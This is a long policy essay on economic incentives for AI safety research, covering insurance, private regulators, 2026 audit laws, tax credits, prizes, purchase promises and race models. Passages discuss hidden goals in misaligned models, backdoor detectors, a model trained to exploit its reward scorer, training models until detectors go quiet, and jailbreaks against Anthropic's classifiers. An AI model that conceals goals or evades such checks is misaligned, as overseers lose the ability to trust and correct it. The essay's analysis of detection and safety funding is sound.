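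Aon's Kevin Kalinich described this problem to the *Financial Times*, AI Central reports. He thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a failure in a widely used model. Other software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

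Shared faults also make it harder for premiums to encourage inventions. A travel agency can add checks to its own AI agent, but only the developer can repair a fault in the underlying model, so an insurer has little reason to give the agency a discount for that part of the risk. The agency's premium gives the developer a reason to repair the fault only if customers can switch to a more reliable model.

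### Safeguards insurers require and techniques they prompt

The evidence that insurers spread known safeguards is fairly good. Boiler owners accepted inspections, and hacked companies adopted multi-factor authentication. Business advisers quoted by Riedenstein now suggest that companies prepare for insurers' withdrawal from AI with methods that already exist: keeping a list of their AI systems, recording what those systems do, and having people control important decisions.

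There is much less evidence that insurers prompt new techniques. One small example is the Hartford loop, an arrangement of pipes that stops a leak from emptying a heating boiler. Heating engineers credit it to the Hartford company, which began recommending it in 1919.

Crash tests are a more important example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, began testing cars in crashes where only the front corner hits an obstacle. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned a good or acceptable rating, and carmakers then redesigned their cars to do better. But the test covered only the driver's side. When the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well, only one would have earned a good rating. Insurers had prompted real engineering work, but much of it was limited to the side that the institute tested.

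No one has yet convincingly traced an AI safety technique to an insurer's demand. Insurers are most likely to prompt the invention of better ways to measure risk, because they need them to set prices. Publishing the measurements could also give AI buyers the safety labels they now lack.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Private companies can also act as regulators. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their system would work as follows:

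1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators.
4. The government checks the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails.

The regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to find cheaper and less disruptive ways to reach the government's targets. They aren't supposed to compete by accepting more harm. This competition could encourage new testing methods, because a regulator with a faster, equally reliable test could win business from its rivals.

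The proposal depends on the government noticing when a private regulator fails. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, says that governments would need enough expertise to evaluate results, and that regulators would have to take the threat of losing their licence seriously. If no AI catastrophe has happened, a government can't judge a regulator by counting them, as it could with car crashes. It would have to use indirect measures that companies can game, such as how often AI agents exceed their permissions in tests.

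### Why paying per violation fails

Governments could pay private regulators extra to do careful work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing this. Under a "bounty" incentive, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays the regulator by default but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour.

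In their model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. In the main example, good tests cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator without them catches none. The government's payment is 1.2 units. The table shows what happens when companies behave safely only if they face good tests.

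| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Regulator's profit with bounties | Regulator's profit with vigilant payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in good tests | Behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Don't invest | Take risks | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty system, the regulator is paid for catching violations, but good tests deter them. The regulator then loses money and stops investing in tests, and companies go back to taking risks. Vigilant payments reward the regulator for keeping companies safe even when there are no violations to catch, so investing is the better choice as long as the payment exceeds the cost of the tests.

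This assumes that the government always finds out what the regulator missed. If it found out only half the time, a regulator that didn't invest would keep an average of 0.6 units, more than the 0.2 it would earn with good tests. The payment would have to exceed 2 units to make investing more profitable. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend that governments keep their own strong ability to monitor AI companies. They also found that some regulators become complacent even with vigilant payments, and that the system can slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low.

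The model is theoretical, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports part of it. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test whether factories invented anything.

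### What the new audit rules require

Four American measures from 2026 give private auditors a role in AI safety, but only the Illinois law makes developers hire one.

| Measure | Who needs an audit | What the auditor must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Meet state criteria to become an "independent verification organization" | The state must set the criteria by 1 January 2028 |
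| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but it applies to AI audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Register, stay independent, and report problems and the limits of the audit | From 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Check compliance with the law and assess internal controls every year | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later |
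| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Assess whether safety controls work as intended | No deadline |

The first law doesn't require any company to hire one of the new organisations, according to its text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

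The companion law sets rules for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't assess its own work, and an individual auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Where appropriate, reports must suggest reasonable remedies for each problem, which will usually be remedies that are already known. The state can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules.

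Illinois's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

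The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to the unredacted documents and forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. But because each developer writes its own plan, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed it. A developer with an undemanding plan could pass without inventing anything or even adopting the best safeguards already known.

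Both states forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, which should stop a developer from openly buying a good report. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one. Neither state assigns auditors at random, as Gujarat did, or makes them repay their fees if they miss a violation. California's power to remove auditors is the closest either state comes to a vigilant incentive, but it works only if someone discovers the violations they missed.

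President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. None has a deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so the companies' results may not be comparable.

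David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the accord. If a company's internal team reported a safety problem, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Like punitive damages for near misses, this would give executives a reason to fix problems but also to discourage reports of them.

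## Paying for solutions with grants, tax credits, prizes and purchase promises

Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums make harm more expensive. A government or charity can also pay for a fix directly, which may be the only way to get research on problems that no customer will pay to solve. Grants and tax credits fund research whether or not it succeeds, while prizes and advance market commitments pay only for results. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated specification.

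Suppose research on a fix costs $20 million, has a 20% chance of working and would earn the developer $80 million if it worked (the figures are invented). The developer expects a return of $16 million, so it doesn't fund the research. A 25% tax credit would cut the cost to $15 million and make the research worthwhile. A $25 million prize would also be enough, because it adds $5 million to the expected return. Either way, the sponsor expects to pay $5 million.

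The two methods differ more when the sponsor has misjudged the problem. If the real chance of success is 2% and developers know it, nobody tries for the prize and the sponsor pays nothing. The tax credit doesn't make the project worthwhile either, but a developer might still claim it by describing other work as safety research. But paying for effort gives researchers money before they succeed, which a university or small company may need, and the sponsor doesn't have to describe the solution in advance.

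A sponsor that pays for results needs a specification that outsiders can check and that is hard to meet without solving the problem. The sponsors of a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, required it to cover strains responsible for at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified. If a sponsor promised to pay for "a safe AI agent", nobody could check whether an agent qualified. A top score on a published list of attacks would be easy to check, but a developer could get one by training on the list, without making the agent safe against other attacks.

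### Tax credits for rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit worth half the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases in people. It also stopped competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease for seven years. At first, companies had to show that a drug would be unprofitable, and very few tried. A 1984 amendment replaced that requirement with a rule that the disease affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

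The blog Healthcare Economist counts 10 approvals of drugs for rare diseases in the 1970s and 564 between 1983 and 2019. That comparison can't show what would have happened without the Orphan Drug Act. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared rare diseases with diseases slightly too common to qualify. He estimated that the Act increased the annual number of new trials by 68% for diseases that doctors had long recognised as rare.

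The increase lasted only a few years for the rarest diseases, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved. It lasted much longer for diseases with more patients. Yin (2008) explains in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase what the drug can earn.

Some companies also got around the limit. A company with a drug for a common disease could seek approval for a narrow group of patients, claim the credit, and then sell the drug to many others, because doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials the Act generated were for artificially divided diseases. At least 10% of the Act's apparent effect came from relabelling trials that companies would have run anyway.

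His evidence is fairly persuasive. Companies rarely subdivided diseases that already qualified, but they did subdivide diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than treating the approved groups of patients would require. The patient limit made the law simple enough to use, but it also gave companies a reason to define diseases narrowly enough to qualify.

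### Bigger markets for vaccines

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, began covering flu vaccination in full. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, so the policies weren't a response to new science.

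Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 new vaccine trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards, that number rose by 1.2 or 1.3 relative to the trend for other diseases. This was a large increase in trials, but Finkelstein estimated that each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to only about six cents a year of extra research spending.

New approvals rose only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal trials or patents, which come earlier in development. Her data on those stages were weaker, so she may have missed a small effect. But her working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes the response as mostly commercialising existing technology. The revival of iterative reconstruction in CT scanners followed a similar pattern.

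### The promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked:

1. A manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a set number of doses each year for no more than $3.50 each.
2. Its share of the fund matched its share of the projected annual need, which was 200 million doses.
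3. It received that money as a bonus on its first sales.

GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, so each qualified for $225 million. Tying the money to capacity prevented a company with a small factory from slowly collecting the whole fund. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Critics dispute how much of this the promise caused. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, pointed out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Light (2011), in *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, called the deal a costly "surplus contract". He had objected from the start, and was one of two people in a working group of 24 who refused to endorse its report, according to the Center for Global Development, the think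 tank that developed the idea.

The evidence supports the critics on research. The first evaluation of the scheme's results for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran it, found that the scheme had very little influence on development because two suitable vaccines were already in advanced trials. The Gavi evaluation after the scheme ended found no evidence that it had accelerated research on new vaccines. The scheme did lead manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. A third vaccine qualified in 2019, but its maker had also received substantial research funding.

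The evidence on supply is more favourable. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the scheme, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without a similar promise. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the promise, and the final evaluation suggests that demand might have been high anyway.

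The scheme therefore provides little evidence about whether a purchase promise can produce an invention. Kremer and colleagues think a promise for a more distant goal could do more good, but they expect politicians to prefer nearly finished products. Companies with such products lobby for them, and politicians can claim success before they leave office. Sponsors of AI safety research could easily make the same choice and reward a filter that developers were about to release.

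### Five more years for antibiotics

A longer monopoly rewards companies without costing the government anything at first. In 2012 Congress gave new antibiotics for serious infections an extra five years of protection from generic copies. In the title of a 2020 article, drug policy researchers Jonathan Darrow and Aaron Kesselheim asked why the law wasn't working. Companies had brought some new antibiotics to market, but most belonged to known classes.

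The reward was small because doctors save a good new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs can't cure, so it sells little. If a drug earns $10 million a year and investors want a 10% return, five extra years of sales starting five years after launch are worth about $24 million at launch. Yin cites an estimate that developing a drug costs $800 million. The extra years are often worth even less, because a patent may already cover them. Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later.

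In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors used them. The fee rewards a company for making the drug available, which is closer to what patients need than paying for each dose would be. A safety technique that developers hope never to use, such as a way to shut down a rogue AI agent, might also need funding that doesn't depend on use.

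### Benefits that take years to prove

Companies may also neglect a solution because it would take too long to test. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this problem in cancer research. A company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes more time if patients already have a good chance of survival.

They give the example of two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early-stage cancer. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that filed when the trial began would have 17 years of protected sales after the shorter trial and two after the longer one.

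| Type of cancer or treatment | Clinical trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|
| Cancer that has come back | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has not spread | 6,083 |
| Prevention | 523 |

This pattern could also mean that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measure, such as a blood-cell count, that stands in for survival. In those cancers, longer survival wasn't associated with less research, which makes the scientific explanation less likely. They also found that long trials discouraged private sponsors more than public ones. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

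Budish and colleagues estimate that the delays cost American patients diagnosed in 2003 about 890,000 years of life. They don't know how much of this loss is due to patents and how much to companies' general impatience. Patents matter less in AI, where developers often rely on secrecy, but impatience could matter more because developers replace their models quickly.

The cancer study suggests two remedies. Governments can fund the slow research themselves, or researchers can find an early measurement that reliably predicts the later benefit. For AI, the second remedy requires evidence that models with good test results also cause less harm years later, and nobody can have that evidence for systems that don't exist yet.

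### Arbel's five rewards for safer AI

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) argues that American politicians are more likely to accept policies that offer rewards than policies that impose restrictions while they see AI as a race with China. He also thinks that research done now would help legislators write better rules later.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
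|---|---|---|
| Safety research credit | Developers pay less tax if they do safety research | Separating safety research from other research |
| Buyer credit | Customers get a discount, perhaps 10%, on certified AI services | Certification needs good tests |
| Procurement preference | Safer developers get priority for government contracts, faster security clearance and access to public data | The government also needs to compare developers |
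| Patents with compulsory licensing | An inventor must let rivals use a technique for a modest, fair fee | Rivals' use may be impossible to detect |
| Public honours | About three organisations a year receive a presidential medal and publish some of their methods | Judges have to recognise a real advance |

The buyer credit and the procurement preference pay for results, so they would reach foreign developers that want American customers. They would also reward a safe product whether its developer invented a safety technique or adopted an existing one. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as a precedent for using government purchases. That programme had a big advantage over one for AI because regulators already knew how to test a vaccine.

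The licensing proposal addresses the problem that an inventor captures only part of a technique's value. But a patent holder has to know who is using the invention. A developer usually can't tell from a rival's product how it was trained, so keeping a technique secret may still pay better than licensing it.

Arbel's evidence for honours is weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate that a national quality award produced benefits worth about 820 times its cost, but these came mainly from companies improving their processes, which mostly means adopting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. He also notes that injury rates are about 50% below average at workplaces in a government safety recognition programme. Safe workplaces are more likely to apply, so the recognition may have caused only part of the difference.

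### Would developers relabel their research?

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. A tax credit could narrow that gap, but developers could instead claim it by relabeling existing research as safety work. Arbel proposes audits to prevent this. He also argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve their models, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when exposure would damage their reputation.

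This reply answers the worry that developers would take money for safety and spend it on something else, but not the worry that they would claim money for work they were already doing. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on research into human feedback, mainly to make its chatbot more helpful. If it describes half of this as alignment research, a 25% credit would pay it $50 million a year without any researcher changing projects.

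Drug companies also had plenty of incentive to develop drugs for common diseases, and a reputation to lose, yet Yin found relabelling. The boundary is less clear in AI than in medicine. A tax official can check whether a disease has fewer than 200,000 patients, but research on human feedback serves both safety and capability. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests detailed documentation and industry benchmarks as safeguards. But Arbel also notes that many safety benchmark scores rise with general ability, so a better score might not show that the research was about safety.

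The reply is therefore too optimistic, but relabelling alone doesn't make the credit a bad idea. Yin estimates that about three quarters of the trials generated by the Orphan Drug Act were not for artificially divided diseases. An AI credit could waste more than a quarter of its money on relabelled work and still pay for some useful research.

A rival proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, has stricter conditions. It would create a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. According to Axios (2025), companies would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish their findings. Publication is the better safeguard, because outside researchers could judge whether the work was about safety. The spending condition would do little to constrain a fast-growing developer, whose safety budget would probably rise anyway.

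Who receives the money also matters. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, models a race between AI developers and finds that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. Money tied to particular research seems less risky than general support for a company, as long as it doesn't free up the developer's other funds for the race.

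### What sponsors have paid for so far

Sponsors have already tried several of these methods on a small scale.

| Programme | What it pays for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | Proposals for making a model report what it knows, even when people can't check | 197 proposals and 32 prizes of up to $20,000, but no solution |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones | 99 entries and 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes |
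| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | New tests of AI safety | Eight winners shared $250,000 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, 2025 | Ways to get past a new safeguard | Four participants passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, from 2025 | Research on keeping AI systems under control and true to human intentions | Grants for 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026 |
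| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do | £59 million committed at the start |

The prizes have been better at finding problems and tests than at finding solutions. One SafeBench winner was AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Its inventors published it in June 2024, less than three months after the competition opened, so they had probably started without the prize in mind. The winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize soon lost some of their value, because Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that performance on six of the 11 improved again in an even larger model.

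Bug bounties pay people who report a flaw. Anthropic used them to test constitutional classifiers, AI models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In the first round, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguard on every forbidden question. That version also refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic made it less restrictive. In a later public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak. The bounty produced good evidence about the safeguard's strength, but Anthropic's own researchers had invented the safeguard.

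Grants suit problems for which nobody can yet describe a finished solution. The Alignment Project began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, partly with money from OpenAI. It also offers researchers computing power, which universities often can't afford. It has awarded 60 grants, but that number doesn't measure what the money achieved. A useful evaluation would compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out and check whether anyone later used their techniques.

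Safeguarded AI might eventually make it easier to pay for results, because a computer can reliably check a proof that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the world. If the model of a power grid leaves out a faulty switch, the proof can be correct and the action still dangerous. The sponsor would also have to check the model, which is probably harder.

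### A purchase promise for detecting hidden goals

A misaligned model might pursue a goal that it conceals from its developer. A tool that could reliably detect such goals would be very valuable, so suppose several governments promise $200 million for one on these terms:

1. The tool examines a model's internal workings and reports any goal that the model pursues but conceals.
2. An independent committee secretly prepares 100 test models and gives 50 of them a hidden goal.
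3. The tool must identify at least 45 of the 50 hidden goals and raise a false alarm on no more than two of the other models.
4. Each team may enter once a year.
5. The inventor receives $50 million for passing. The other $150 million follows over five years if the tool keeps passing on new models.
6. The inventor must license the tool to any developer for a capped fee.

These terms deal with some of the ordinary problems. Secret test models stop inventors from training on the answers, and later payments give them a reason to keep the tool up to date. The limit on entries reduces the role of luck. A tool that finds 80% of hidden goals on average has about a 5% chance of finding at least 45 out of 50. If ten teams entered such tools and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 45 is about 39%. The committee could lower that chance by using more models, at greater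 expense.

The specification starts to fail at the second step, because the committee knows only about goals it has planted. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested simple detectors on models trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. The detectors scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they distinguished dangerous from harmless responses. The researchers warned that the training might have made the bad behaviour unusually easy to detect. A similar detector might win the $200 million but miss a goal that had developed by accident.

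More realistic test models would help. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. This was a harder test, but the researchers had still planted the hidden goal themselves. Testing the real problem would require a collection of models whose hidden goals arose naturally, along with a reliable answer key, and nobody has that yet.

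The other 50 models pose a similar problem. The committee can avoid planting a goal in them but can't be sure that they have none. If the tool reports a goal, the result might be an error or a real goal the committee didn't know about, and the rules would count either one as a false alarm.

Even a tool that performed as well on real models as on the test might be hard to use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have hidden goals, and the tool finds 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 4%. It would correctly flag nine models and wrongly flag about 40, so fewer than one alarm in five would be right. A developer facing a costly delay would be tempted to dismiss the alarm. Developers could also train a model until the alarm stopped, which might remove the goal or merely make it harder to detect. A committee assessing a pneumococcal vaccine doesn't have this problem, because the bacterium doesn't change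 in response to the assessment.

The sponsor could narrow the promise to detecting planted triggers, which would be useful against sabotage and much easier to check. It could also pay rival teams for each test model that the tool misclassifies, which would make the test harder to pass with a shallow method. For hidden goals that arise naturally, grants look better for now, including grants to study how such goals develop and to build more realistic test models. A purchase promise would make more sense once researchers can show that success on those models predicts success on real ones.

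## Allowing for competition, speed and harm the firm never pays for

Fines, standards and prizes are all less effective when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, when developers are racing one another, or when AI changes faster than researchers can respond. A legislator who has estimated a policy's effect assuming none of these conditions should lower the estimate for each one.

### A developer that can't pay

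A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its AI agents have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage (the figures are invented). A $2 billion research project would cut that chance to 0.5%. The project would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the project would reduce its own expected losses by only $250 million, and the developer doesn't fund it.

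Harsher liability makes no difference, because a court that orders the developer to pay $2 trillion will still collect only $50 billion. The developer would have to be worth $400 billion for the project to pay for itself. The developer also has little financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A technique that limited the damage to $100 billion would prevent 90% of the harm but still leave the developer bankrupt.

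Instruments that act before the harm occurs work better. A standard can keep a product off the market even if its maker has few assets, and a prize is worth as much to a small company as to a large one. Punitive damages for near misses also help, because the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent. Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers sold enough cover, and their AI policies cover only a tiny fraction of a loss this size.

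### What lower risk is worth to everyone else

For the worst risks, the gap between private and social value could be enormous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much of its income the United States should spend to make it less likely that AI kills everyone. His main case rests on these assumptions:

- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use when they write safety rules.
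- Without any safety spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives once, in ten years' time.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The average American is about 40 and has perhaps 40 years left. In ten years, 30 of those would remain, worth $7.5 million, or about 120 times a year's consumption after discounting. Half of a 1% risk of losing that is worth about 60% of a year's income. Jones multiplies this 0.6 by the ten years of spending and by its 50% effectiveness to get 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. Because returns diminish as spending rises, Jones also calculates the best amount, which is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

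If the risk were 0.1%, the same calculation would give 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

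A developer has far less at stake than the country as a whole. On Jones's valuation, halving a 1% risk is worth $50,000 to each American, or about $17 trillion nationally. A developer worth $1 trillion would protect $5 billion of its own expected value, so its appropriable share of the national benefit is about 0.03%. Its staff would also be protecting their own lives, but at $50,000 each, 5,000 employees would add only $250 million.

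Jones's weakest assumption is the rate at which spending buys safety, which nobody has measured. The theory of directed technical change assumes a probability of success in much the same way. Jones also assumes that someone will develop advanced AI, so he doesn't compare safety spending with slowing development. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that developers will spend enough on their own, but a much weaker guide to how much public money researchers could use well.

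### A race to build the first powerful AI

Tsoy's model has a single developer. Competition between developers adds a reason to skimp on safety, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe with a simple model:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
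3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level s that is best for it given the others' choices. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

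The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, meaning the possible difference in capability is twice the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. The percentages are chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
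| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams make these races more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does information, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all the capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, so a close race is very dangerous.

This could worry a legislator who wants developers to publish more, though the information in the model is about capability, and publishing safety results would be a different kind of disclosure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that making capability public can help. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, although those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In their model, public information is less risky than private information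 unless a small lead almost decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything, that every precaution slows development, and that no law or customer intervenes. The second assumption matters most for the invention of safety techniques, because a technique that slowed nobody down would appeal to every team, even in a fierce race. Racing therefore mainly discourages developers from using techniques that slow them a lot, and it leaves them some reason to look for ones that slow them less, if they can spare the researchers.

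### Punishing the reckless or helping the careful

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds incentives to a race with many rounds. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1, while careless ones pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s. Both earn something each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A disaster wipes out all of a careless developer's gains with probability p. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

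Suppose carelessness makes a developer 50% faster. If p is above 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off as a group if everyone were careful, but competition pushes them to be careless. Below 33%, carelessness is better for the group as well.

That last result looks alarming, since few people would accept a 30% chance of disaster. It arises because the model includes only the developers' losses. If a disaster also hurt bystanders, safety would be the better choice for society at much lower risks, and intervention would be needed over a wider range of risks.

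In Han and colleagues' model, a careful developer can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. It can also reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it. Strong punishment can make safety the winning strategy throughout the middle range, but in one version of the model it does this by stopping both developers. Where the risk is low, punishment can also hold back useful innovation. Rewards avoid this problem and can speed up development while keeping it safe.

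This supports rewards only up to a point, because rivals in the model can see perfectly who is careful. A government might make matters worse if it speeds up a developer because a safety test made it look more careful than it is. The model's punishments also slow a company down, whereas a fine takes its money and may not slow it. Delaying a careless developer's next release would be closer to what Han and colleagues studied.

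### When a safety improvement increases risk

An invention can work exactly as intended and still leave people in more danger. Suppose a developer can release a limited AI agent with a 2% chance of causing a disaster or a more powerful one with a 20% chance. To get ahead of its rivals, it would accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, so it releases the limited agent. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful agent. At 10%, it is now within the developer's tolerance, so the developer switches and the chance of a disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If the researchers had cut the risk to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer. (These figures are invented.)

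Economists call this risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analyse it in a race between two states to deploy a technology. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster harms both states, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one. When the competitors are holding back their riskiest technology, making that technology safer does less good than expected and can even do harm.

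Safety also depends on the gap between the competitors. If they are bitter enemies and the trailing state has a realistic chance of winning, it will cut corners to overtake, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the trailing state has little chance, it won't cut corners until it has caught up. A policy that slows one country's developers could therefore make some races safer and others more dangerous.

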